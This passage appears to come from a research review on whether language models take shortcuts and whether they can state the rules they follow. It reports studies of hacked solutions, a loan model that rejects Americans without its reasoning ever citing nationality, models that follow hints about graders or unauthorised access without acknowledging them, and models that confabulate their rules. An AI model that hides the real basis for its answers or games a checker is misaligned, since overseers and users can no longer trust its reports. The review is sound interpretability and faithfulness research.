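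Easy questions are an obvious source of false alarms, because a model that can answer at once without a shortcut will also have high confidence from the first step. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths problems, where this should be less common, so the method may do worse on an ordinary mixture of questions. They also tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Cue removal supplied the labels in both hint settings, so any response it mislabelled by chance also raises or lowers the new signal's score.

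### Auditing the solution

On the hardest science problems, there may be doubt about how a model reached a correct answer even when there is no planted cue or faulty checker. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, had other models audit written solutions to problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The auditor looks for a step that uses search, guessing or recall in place of the skill the problem was meant to test. A solution may use a different method from the official one, as long as the method exercises that skill and establishes the answer rather than only showing that a guess fits the conditions. For instance, it may try out possible roots of an equation if it covers every possibility.

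Deciding whether a solution is a shortcut requires judgement, and one of the paper's examples is debatable. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, found that the primes must lie near 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six consecutive primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaced a derivation from number theory. But a number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so finding six primes with the right product proves that they are the answer. The search is a shortcut only if the problem was meant to test something other than finding the primes.

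To measure the auditor's errors, the researchers had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions. The final auditor, a panel of three models that never judge their own work, agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the specialists had passed and missed 39% of those they had called hacks. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so the study cannot measure how often specialists agree with each other.

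The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. It also flagged many correct answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest share of its correct answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

Because the panel missed more hacks than it invented, the paper treats all these rates as lower bounds. That follows only where hacks are common. If a share $h$ of the solutions are hacks, a panel with these error rates will flag

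$$0.61h+0.17(1-h)$$

of them, which is less than $h$ only when $h$ is above about 30%. If the true rate were 10%, the panel would report about 21%. The error rates clearly vary, since 2.2% is far less than the 17% that false alarms alone should have produced on the easy problems. One likely reason is that the 300 solutions the specialists labelled all answered hard problems, on which a sound solution is harder to tell from a hack. The high rates may well be underestimates, but a low rate on hard problems, like Gemini's, could just as easily be too high.

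### From a shortcut to a lack of understanding

People often move from "it uses a shortcut" to "it does not understand the task". Written out, the argument is:

1. The model's right answers on this task come from a certain rule.
2. That rule is a shortcut, because it uses something other than what the task was meant to test.
3. Anyone who understood the task would answer it from what it was meant to test.
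4. So the model does not understand the task.

The third premise is false as it stands. A student who knows calculus may answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the silly options, because that is quicker. To reach its conclusion, the argument also has to assume that the model has no better method to use when the shortcut is gone. Researchers can test this assumption.

Ren and colleagues told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and overall accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so for most of the answers lost, the models apparently had no proper derivation to offer instead. But on competition maths, one version of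 the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so there the models had sometimes guessed answers they could have derived.

The first two premises also need care, as one study shows. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of sums such as a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d. The model had to give the value of c without writing any steps. When the lines of every training problem came in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve chains of up to five steps perfectly. It also solved 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains, lengths it had never seen in training. By swapping activations between problems, the researchers found that the model worked out each intermediate result and used it in the next step.

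When Lin and colleagues shuffled the lines in training, the same kind of model learned a worse method. On five-step problems it got 92% right if no line subtracted a variable, 20% if one line did and 4% if two did. Their explanation is that the model strings the numbers together. Given a=6+2 and b=a−3, it can compute 6+2−3 without working out a. Given b=3−a, this doesn't work, because the 6 and the 2 have to change sign.

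Whether the transformer reasoned step by step or took a shortcut depended here on the order of lines in its training data. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews other studies in which models learned to combine facts internally only after training continued long past the point of memorisation, or only when the training data contained many such combinations.

Lin and colleagues say that even the successful model relies on a fixed pattern, since each variable it needs comes from the line before and it never has to look one up. The model is doing the task if the examiner meant to test arithmetic, but avoiding it if the examiner meant to test keeping track of variables, so the second premise can be true or false of the same network.

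The researchers also tested four large models from 2024, which they told to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two lines subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems without such lines. A rule that strings the numbers together can explain this difference, which problem length alone cannot. But nobody looked inside these models for the rule, and the test did not measure what they can do when they write the steps down.

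#### Two accounts of what is going on inside

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three levels of it and reject the idea that a model as a whole either understands or doesn't. At the lowest level, a network has a single internal feature that responds to a thing however the text describes it. One such feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. At the second level, the network connects such features into facts and tracks how a situation changes. At the highest, it replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them, as the network that adds by rotation did.

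A model can represent the structure of a task and also use crude heuristics. One example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of play to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations, and when they altered this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. But it seemed to rely on the board less near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it switches to simpler heuristics once few empty squares are left. A test that used only endgames might therefore detect a shortcut, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had no grasp of the board.

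This is a good reply to the argument, but if a network can have both understanding and shortcuts, finding a sound procedure in it doesn't show that it will use that procedure on the next question. Someone who thinks understanding has to be dependable could accept every experiment and still not call this understanding.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would avoid the word "reasoning" on more general grounds. Reasoning is usually defined as thinking in a logical and systematic way. Højer describes a language model as a function that assigns to each text a probability for every possible next token. Training fits these probabilities to the data, and nothing in training forces them to respect logic. If a model gives the same answer to two logically equivalent questions, it does so because of patterns in its training data, and it may fail on the next pair. Højer therefore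 prefers the word "inference", in its statistical sense.

The description is correct, but it proves less than Højer wants. It fits the network that memorised its sums and the network that adds by rotation equally well, since each assigns probabilities to next tokens, and those two differ in just the respect that matters here. A lack of guarantees is also compatible with a sound procedure that happens to have formed. The useful part of the paper is a proposal for measurement. Take a change $t$ to the input $x$ that preserves its logic, such as a change of names, and measure how far the model's probabilities move:

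$$d\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The smaller the $\varepsilon$ for which this holds, the less the model depends on things that should not matter. We can therefore measure $\varepsilon$ instead of arguing about a word, and a shortcut that depends on names would give a large $\varepsilon$.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour, a rule they adapted from a principle in animal psychology. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the network has the ability. If a model got its answers by a shortcut, those answers are not evidence that it understands the task. They are not evidence that it lacks understanding either, until someone has tested the model with the shortcut removed.

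### Explaining a subject and tracing a mechanism

Haiku cannot state how it adds, but this does not show that it fails to understand addition. This argument is separate from the one about shortcuts, and it would be a bad argument even if Haiku had never used a shortcut.

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon". Most of them could not state the rule for ordering adjectives, and none could describe the brain activity that applies it, yet they understand the phrase. Similarly, Haiku's account of 36+59 explains the arithmetic correctly but does not describe the network's mechanism. Finding the mistake in someone else's sum or saying what carrying is for would be a better test of the model's understanding of addition. If a machine printed out its own attribution graph but got its sums wrong, nobody would say that it understood addition.

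The reply has limits. In some tasks, explaining the basis for a decision is part of the job. A doctor who gives the right diagnosis but cannot say which findings support it has done only part of the work, because the patient is entitled to that explanation. A model that cannot describe its circuits also differs from one whose explanations have no connection with its answers. Suppose a model explains fluently why crushing chest pain suggests a heart attack, but diagnoses reflux whenever the doctor mentions reflux. It can state the medical facts but does not use them to reach its diagnoses. This counts against its understanding of diagnosis, whether or not it can report on its activations.

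### What an observer gains by knowing the rule

The people who use a model also need to understand it, and a shortcut matters to them even if nobody uses the word "understanding". The following example is invented.

A hospital has two models that read a doctor's notes and decide whether the patient needs a heart specialist. Model A uses a rule based on the symptoms. The rule is always right, but the model makes a random error in applying it in 2% of cases. Model B always repeats the doctor's suspicion. The hospital tests both models on 10,000 past cases from its experienced doctors, whose suspicion agrees with the symptom rule 98% of the time. It then lends the models to a clinic staffed by trainees, whose suspicion agrees with the rule only 60% of the time.

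| | Model A (symptoms) | Model B (suspicion) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 10,000 test cases | about 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Right on the 200 test cases where the rules disagree | about 196 | 0 |
| Right on 10,000 cases at the clinic | about 9,800 | 6,000 |

Both models score 98% on the test. A manager who knows only that score will expect about 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases at the clinic, but Model B will make 4,000.

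The test data contained enough information to prevent this. All of Model B's mistakes fall on the 200 cases where the doctor was wrong, while Model A's are scattered, with only about four among those 200. But someone has to think of the doctor's suspicion as a possible rule before they have a reason to pick out those cases. Reading 100 random cases would not be a reliable substitute, since there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 would be among them.

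Someone who knows Model B's rule can do much better than the manager. They can predict every answer it gives, right or wrong, at either place. They can also predict its accuracy anywhere else, because it equals the rate at which the local doctors are right. At a clinic where that rate is 90%, Model B will score 90%. These predictions require knowing only the model's operational principle, not how the network finds the doctor's suspicion in the notes or in which layer.

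Real test data can fail to expose a shortcut. Suppose the hospital had used the doctors' own final decisions as the "correct" answers. Where a doctor had been wrong throughout, the test would have marked Model B's shortcut answer right and Model A's answer wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real system that failed in much the same way. It detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Anyone who knew this rule could have predicted the failure before seeing any new scans, because the rule relied on recognising hospitals the system had already seen.

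## Using a rule and being able to state it

The easiest way to learn a model's rule would be to ask the model. Researchers can check whether this works only if they already know the rule, and they seldom know the rules that a model picks up in ordinary training. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to compare Haiku's account of its addition with a graph that leaves out part of the computation.

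Alternatively, researchers can train a model on examples that all follow one rule, without ever stating the rule. They then test whether the model follows the rule on new inputs, and ask it what the rule is. *Articulation* means correctly stating in words a rule that one's behaviour follows.

### People who follow rules they cannot state

Psychologists studied this in people long before anyone studied it in language models. In 1967 Arthur Reber had students memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings had been generated by an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to pick out the new strings that obeyed them. The students did much better than chance but could not state the rules.

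Later psychologists doubted that the students had learned the grammar at all. Someone who only remembers that certain pairs and triples of letters came up often can sort many new strings correctly, and people can often report such fragments when asked. The students' accounts may have fit the rule they were using fairly well while fitting Reber's poorly. The same doubt applies to every experiment with planted rules, because a model may pass the researchers' tests by using a similar rule instead of the planted one.

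Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave schoolchildren problems of the form a+b−b, such as 18+5−5, where the answer is always the first number. After each problem, they asked the child how he or she had solved it. Most of the children went through a stage in which they answered too fast to have added and subtracted, but still said they had. They reported using the shortcut only later.

### Sorting strings of words

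*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an experiment similar to Reber's on GPT-3 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Each input was a string of five words labeled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard".

The researchers altered inputs in 15 ways to check whether a model was following a similar rule instead of the intended one. For example, they misspelled the crucial word, capitalised it or replaced "cat" with the Spanish "gato". A model that still gives the right label is following the intended rule or one very close to it. The researchers concede that it might be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is made up, and that no practical test would detect the difference.

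GPT-3 did not follow most of the rules from examples alone, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 300 ordinary inputs and 500 altered ones. For ten kinds of rule, it then got more than 90% right on both. When asked to state the rule in words, it scored 0% on all ten. When asked to choose between two rules, it scored above 50% on only six. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each kind had been held out once. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one.

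The prompt that asked GPT-3 to state the rule also contained 32 labelled examples, and the researchers found that 16 were enough for a person to work the rule out. GPT-3 therefore failed at a task that required no self-knowledge, so the result is not clear evidence that using a rule is completely separate from being able to state it.

GPT-4's success is ambiguous for the same reason, because it may have worked out the rule from the examples it was shown. Without fine-tuning, and with 64 labelled examples in its prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, against 7% for GPT-3. The comparison is also uneven, because each model was tested on the three kinds of rule it classified best, and these could differ between models. Sherburn and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, since the right rule might also be the most likely text to come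 next. A test of self-knowledge has to hide the examples from the model when it explains itself.

### A subtraction that nobody mentions

In an informal experiment from 2026, researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing out any working: sorting numbers, looking up a colour in a pair of tables, playing a small board game and solving chess puzzles. They then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

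In the most instructive task, the lookup task, the prompt contains two tables, one matching Greek letters to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. The model receives two letters and must reply with a colour. In an invented example, the first table lists α as 14 and δ as 9, and the second lists 5 as green, 9 as red, 14 as blue and 23 as yellow. The right answer for α and δ is green, because 14−9=5. Nothing in the prompt mentions subtraction, so the model has to learn this step from its training examples.

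The model needs this step to answer correctly. The researchers drew up new tables for every example, so no letter has a fixed number, no number has a fixed colour, and memorising answers doesn't help. Once the tables are given, the right colour depends only on the difference between the two numbers. A network might find the difference by subtracting, by counting up from the smaller number, or by trying each number in the second table to see whether adding it to the smaller number gives the larger one. These are different algorithms with the same operational principle, and an explanation that leaves out the difference is wrong about all of them.

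The models became good at the tasks, but the researchers concluded that they were generally unable to say how they did them. When asked, the models usually still gave an answer. In the board game, each player has one piece on a four-by-four grid and can capture the other only by moving from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a chequerboard. One trained model said that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot, which is not a rule of the game. The evidence from chess is weaker because long training on moves alone damaged the models' ability to say anything sensible about chess, so they would have been unable to explain their moves even if they had access to the reasons.

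The researchers also tried a version of the lookup task with addition, in which α and δ would give yellow. The trained model stated the hidden step correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but the researchers later found that it had been guessing, because it had named addition about as often before any training. Someone who sees two numbers and a table to look up a third may well think of adding them, so a correct answer here was not evidence that the model could articulate what it had learned.

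The rate at which an untrained model states the rule is the *guessing baseline*. Call it $g$, and call the rate after training $r$. If the trained model knows the rule a fraction $k$ of the time and otherwise guesses as before, then

$$r=k+(1-k)g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{r-g}{1-g}.$$

The same score after training can mean almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on the score before training. Suppose a trained model names the right rule 40% of the time. Then $k$ is about 3% if it did so 38% of the time before training, and about 39% if it did so 2% of the time.

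The formula assumes that training doesn't change how a model guesses, but it may. In a variant of the board game, the researchers let the models reason in writing and used reinforcement learning to reward good moves. Before training, both models said they did not know the rules. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b still said so, but Llama confidently stated wrong rules. If Llama had guessed a rule correctly by luck, it would have counted as knowledge when measured against a baseline from the untrained model, which did not guess.

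Sorting was the only one of the four tasks that the models could explain tolerably well. It is a poor test because anyone would guess increasing order first, and the sorted list was already in the conversation when the model explained it. Even so, the models sometimes described sorting the numbers alphabetically, as if they were words.

### A loan officer that leaves out the reason

In these tasks the researchers asked for the rule, but a preliminary experiment from 2025 tested whether a model would state the rule without being asked. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on invented loan applications that listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a recommendation. In the main version, it was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting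 every American.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where the model restated who was applying.

In one pair of loan applications, a Canadian and an American were both 65-year-old male administrators who wanted $5,000, earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model approved the Canadian's loan, writing that his deficit was too small to be a major concern, but rejected the American and described the same deficit as a sign of financial strain.

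However, the written reasoning did affect the recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 responses that never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality evidently influenced the assessment of the applicant's finances, which then largely determined the recommendation. The reasoning was still unfaithful because it did not mention nationality's influence.

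The model did not learn to cite nationality, even though nothing penalised it for doing so. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, and this model did not write "approve, because the applicant is Canadian". Reluctance to discriminate openly may also have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also planted other rules, some based on more acceptable grounds such as occupation and education. The model learned nearly all of them, and the rate at which it cited the deciding factor changed little.

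A rule about income showed how hard it is to measure whether a model can state a rule it uses. The model nearly always discusses income, so the program that graded its reasoning counted income as stated. But the model would discuss income in much the same words while drawing opposite conclusions from similar figures, so mentioning income was not enough to state the rule.

The loan experiment measured only what the model volunteered, so it also leaves open whether the model could have named nationality if asked directly.

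### A hidden city and a function with no name

Models have been much better at stating other planted rules. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as "City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney". One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second narrows it to the points where two circles cross, and a third usually identifies it. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match a number it had memorised.

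In a new conversation, with no distances in the prompt, the researchers asked the model to name the hidden city. It answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also use the knowledge to answer other questions. When they asked about a typical food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the model put 57% of its probability on the right dish.

A second task comes closer to testing whether a model can state a rule. The model learned 19 arithmetic functions, such as $x+14$ or $x$ divided by 3 and rounded down, under meaningless names like "rkadzu". Its training examples gave inputs and outputs but no definitions. Afterwards it could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions. It could also do this for additions with large constants, such as $x+883$, which are less likely to have appeared often in its original training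 text.

Treutlein and colleagues controlled for guessing more carefully than most. An untrained model gives an artificially low baseline because it often refuses to define a function it hasn't seen. They therefore asked the trained model about the wrong names and counted how often it still gave the definition being tested. A model that has learned which 19 functions exist, but not which name belongs to which, would be right about one time in 19 and would score the same on this baseline. On the whole, the models did clearly better than the baseline.

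This may not be self-knowledge. That City 50337 is Paris is a fact about a city, and the definition of "rkadzu" is a fact about a function, though it is also the rule the model follows when it sees that name. In another task, the functions had no names. Each training example used one of two functions, such as $x-1$ and $3x$, without saying which, and gave three inputs with their outputs. GPT-3.5 learned to do this almost perfectly. When asked to choose the right pair of functions from a list, it beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. The paper suggests that a name may give the model somewhere to store what it has learned, but having to keep two functions apart also makes this task harder.

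### Reporting a trait

A model can also report some things about its own behavior. The best-known demonstration is *Tell me about yourself* by Betley and colleagues (2025). According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model in that study that had learned from examples to write code with security flaws could state, "The code I write is insecure," though nobody had trained it to describe itself.

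Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They trained one model to prefer risky bets, one to write insecure code, and others to steer the user into saying a certain word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it themselves. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

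They also wanted to know how small a change would do. They left the original weights alone and trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, of the simplest kind in a single layer. In a further step they replaced the adapter with a fixed list of numbers $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ in the same way whatever the input:

$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

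| Planted behaviour | Correct self-descriptions with the adapter | With the fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers risky bets | 100% | 100% |
| Writes insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Steers towards "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Steers towards "spring" | 56% | 61% |

Many of the questions allow only a one-word answer, so here too a model could be right by guessing. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vector for risky bets and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as correct. This gives some idea of how often guessing succeeds, and the models were evidently not agreeing to just any bad description of themselves.

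The fixed vector suggests that the models were reporting a trait. Adding the same vector whatever the prompt can make a model bolder in every bet it considers. The vector cannot by itself perform a subtraction, because the result depends on the numbers in the prompt, although it might activate a subtraction routine the network already has. So a trait may be easy to report because it shifts the model's description of itself along with its behaviour. Later work develops this idea in terms of the character, or "persona", a model plays.

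### Reporting how much each factor counts

A model that can call itself risk-seeking has told us little about any particular choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested for something more exact. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats. The two options always differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character takes the option $o$ with the higher total

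$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and the weight $\omega_i$ says how much that attribute counts, and in which direction.

The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so the models could not use common sense to guess them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from the models' later choices, and asked the models for those weights directly in separate conversations.

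A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports rose and fell exactly with the real weights, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained models' answers to the same questions correlated with these weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. This is solid evidence that the trained models could partly report their weights, since the prompt contained nothing to copy from. But even GPT-4o's reports account for under a third of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared is 0.29). People do not always do better. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found for human reports of this kind, but they also cite work that found people much less accurate, including a classic paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977).

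A model can learn the weights without learning to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, an open model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well. Before training, every model but the smallest already described its own preferences better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on arbitrary preferences changed the models' choices, and their reports no longer matched them. Only the largest model's reports began to match its choices again. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions gave reports that were somewhat contrary to their choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

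They then adjusted the training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model and tested it as training progressed. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. Use came before accurate report, as Siegler and Stern had seen in their pupils. Anyone who had stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model could use its preferences but not state them.

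### What separates the successes from the failures

Training time is therefore one factor that researchers have tested, but its effect varies between models. Atkinson and colleagues found no such delay in Gemma 4, another family of open models. Either the reports improved along with the choices, or the reports stayed poor to the end of training.

They also tested where in the network the learning takes place. When they trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, its reports of its preferences were unfaithful. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate. Training only the later layers never had this effect. They hypothesize that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough, because anything the later layers add comes too late for earlier layers to use.

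Another comparison in the same paper holds the rule constant. The researchers took versions of the 32-billion-parameter model from after 1,000 and 3,000 training steps and taught both the preferences of one new character from identical data. They kept 32 pairs in which both versions chose well but only the later version gave accurate reports. Because they selected the pairs for this contrast, we cannot tell from them how common it is. But the pairs show that one network can report a rule that another cannot, even when both learned it from the same examples to a similar standard, so the rule alone cannot fully explain whether a network can report it.

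Model size also affects how well a model can state what it has learned, though there is no fixed threshold. In both Qwen3 and Gemma 4, only the largest version tested learned to report its preferences accurately after ordinary training of all its layers. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at stating what it had learned on all four tasks they gave to both. On three of these, GPT-4 was no better at the task it had been trained on, so the gain was in articulation. But GPT-4o-mini did almost as well as GPT-4o, and a 9-billion-parameter model identified its preference for risk every time. The models that failed on the hidden subtraction had 8 and 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

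Models may be able to report a trait or a single factor but not a procedure with several steps. This would explain why they could report risk-taking and insecure code but not the hidden subtraction or the board game. It is still a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in their models, training and questions. Two results don't fit it: GPT-3 could not state the single factor "contains the word 'lizard'", and GPT-4o reported five weights at once. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who used the same model and training for functions of differing complexity. GPT-3.5 could define most functions that added a constant, but it struggled with those that combined multiplication with addition. This suggests that each extra step makes a function harder to state, unless the model had also learned to compute the more complex functions less well.

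Narrow training may be another reason that models can use a rule without being able to state it. The researchers behind the subtraction task noticed that their models learned very narrowly. A model that could sort a list often had trouble inserting one new number into a sorted list. Knowledge that does not carry over to a slightly different task may not carry over to a question about the task either. The more successful experiments tended to use more variety, such as 100 characters or 19 functions in many wordings, but none of them varied the breadth of training while holding the rest constant. The pairs of 32-billion-parameter models complicate this explanation, because training on a single character's choices was enough for an accurate report when the network had already had enough training on other characters.

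Finally, some rules are easier to guess than others, which can make a model look better or worse at articulation than it is. The addition version of the lookup task made the models look better because the rule was the obvious guess. A shortcut has the opposite effect, because the obvious guess is that the model uses the intended rule, and it doesn't. A model that repeats the doctor's suspicion and has no knowledge of its own rule will say that it goes by the symptoms, since that is how people expect a diagnosis to be made.

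## Whether reasoning written before the answer mentions the shortcut

A chain of thought can help produce the answer, so it may reveal the rule a model follows better than an explanation written afterward. It can still omit the rule, as when the loan model's reasoning never cited nationality, but that model had been specially trained to follow a strange rule. To find out how often ordinary models leave out what influenced them, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

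### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model the question without a hint and record its answer, $a_0$.
2. Choose one of the wrong options, $t$, at random. Ask the question again with a hint that favours $t$, for example that a Stanford professor believes $t$ is correct, and record the new answer, $a_1$.
3. Keep the case only if $a_1=t$ and $a_0\neq t$, which suggests that the hint changed the answer.
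4. Read the chain of thought in each of these cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

The *admission rate* is then

$$\frac{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. With the hint, it switches to the professor's answer on 150 of them, and it acknowledges the professor in its reasoning on 60 of those 150. The admission rate is 60/150, or 40%. The other 350 questions do not count, even if the model wrote on some of them that the professor was mistaken.

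As with cue removal, chance can distort the result. Some of the 150 switches may have been accidental, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to mention. If 15 switches were accidental and none of them mentioned the professor, the true rate would be 60/135, or 44%. Young ran each question only once without the hint, so we can't tell from his results how often answers switch by chance.

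The admission rate also does not measure how often hints change answers. In Young's results, averaged over the kinds of hint, hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers 44.6% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5's 20.2% of the time, though the models had similar admission rates of 68.3% and 73.1%. Someone relying on the reasoning needs to know how often a hint changes the answer without being acknowledged, which happened in roughly 14% of Qwen's answers and only about 5% of MiniMax's.

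### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an early test by Turpin and colleagues (2023) on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The researchers arranged the options so that the correct one always came in the same position, for example B. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position and justified whichever option they chose. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the question cannot have produced the reasoning and the reasoning alone produced the answer, because the answer changed with something the reasoning never mentioned.

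In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint, some of them innocent remarks and others statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to the news report *Reasoning for No Reason*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young notes that the chains that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

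Young's own study, from March 2026, tested twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Its 498 questions ranged from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. The study did not cover the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

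Admission rates evidently depend on the test as well as the model, so only comparisons within one study are safe. These higher figures therefore shouldn't be read as progress since 2025. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. He suggests the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and Young cites one on logic puzzles in which it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

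Even within one study, the results depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, a judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor" followed by "believed", and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Admission rate, judge | Admission rate, word search and panel |
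|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint has the highest rate by word search and the second lowest by the other method. A likely explanation is that models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if they had found it themselves. A word search counts this as an admission, but the reasoning would mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose the answer. The loan study had the same problem with its rule about income.

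The judge's figures suggest that models acknowledge hints that involve breaking rules more often than social pressure from an expert or from their own past answers. Accidental switches could account for part of this difference. The hint about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If 3% of all runs would have switched to that option anyway, the hint didn't cause about 180 of the 650 switches, and the share of the rest that acknowledged it could be as high as 49%, instead of 35.5%. That would still be the lowest rate of the five after the same correction to the others.

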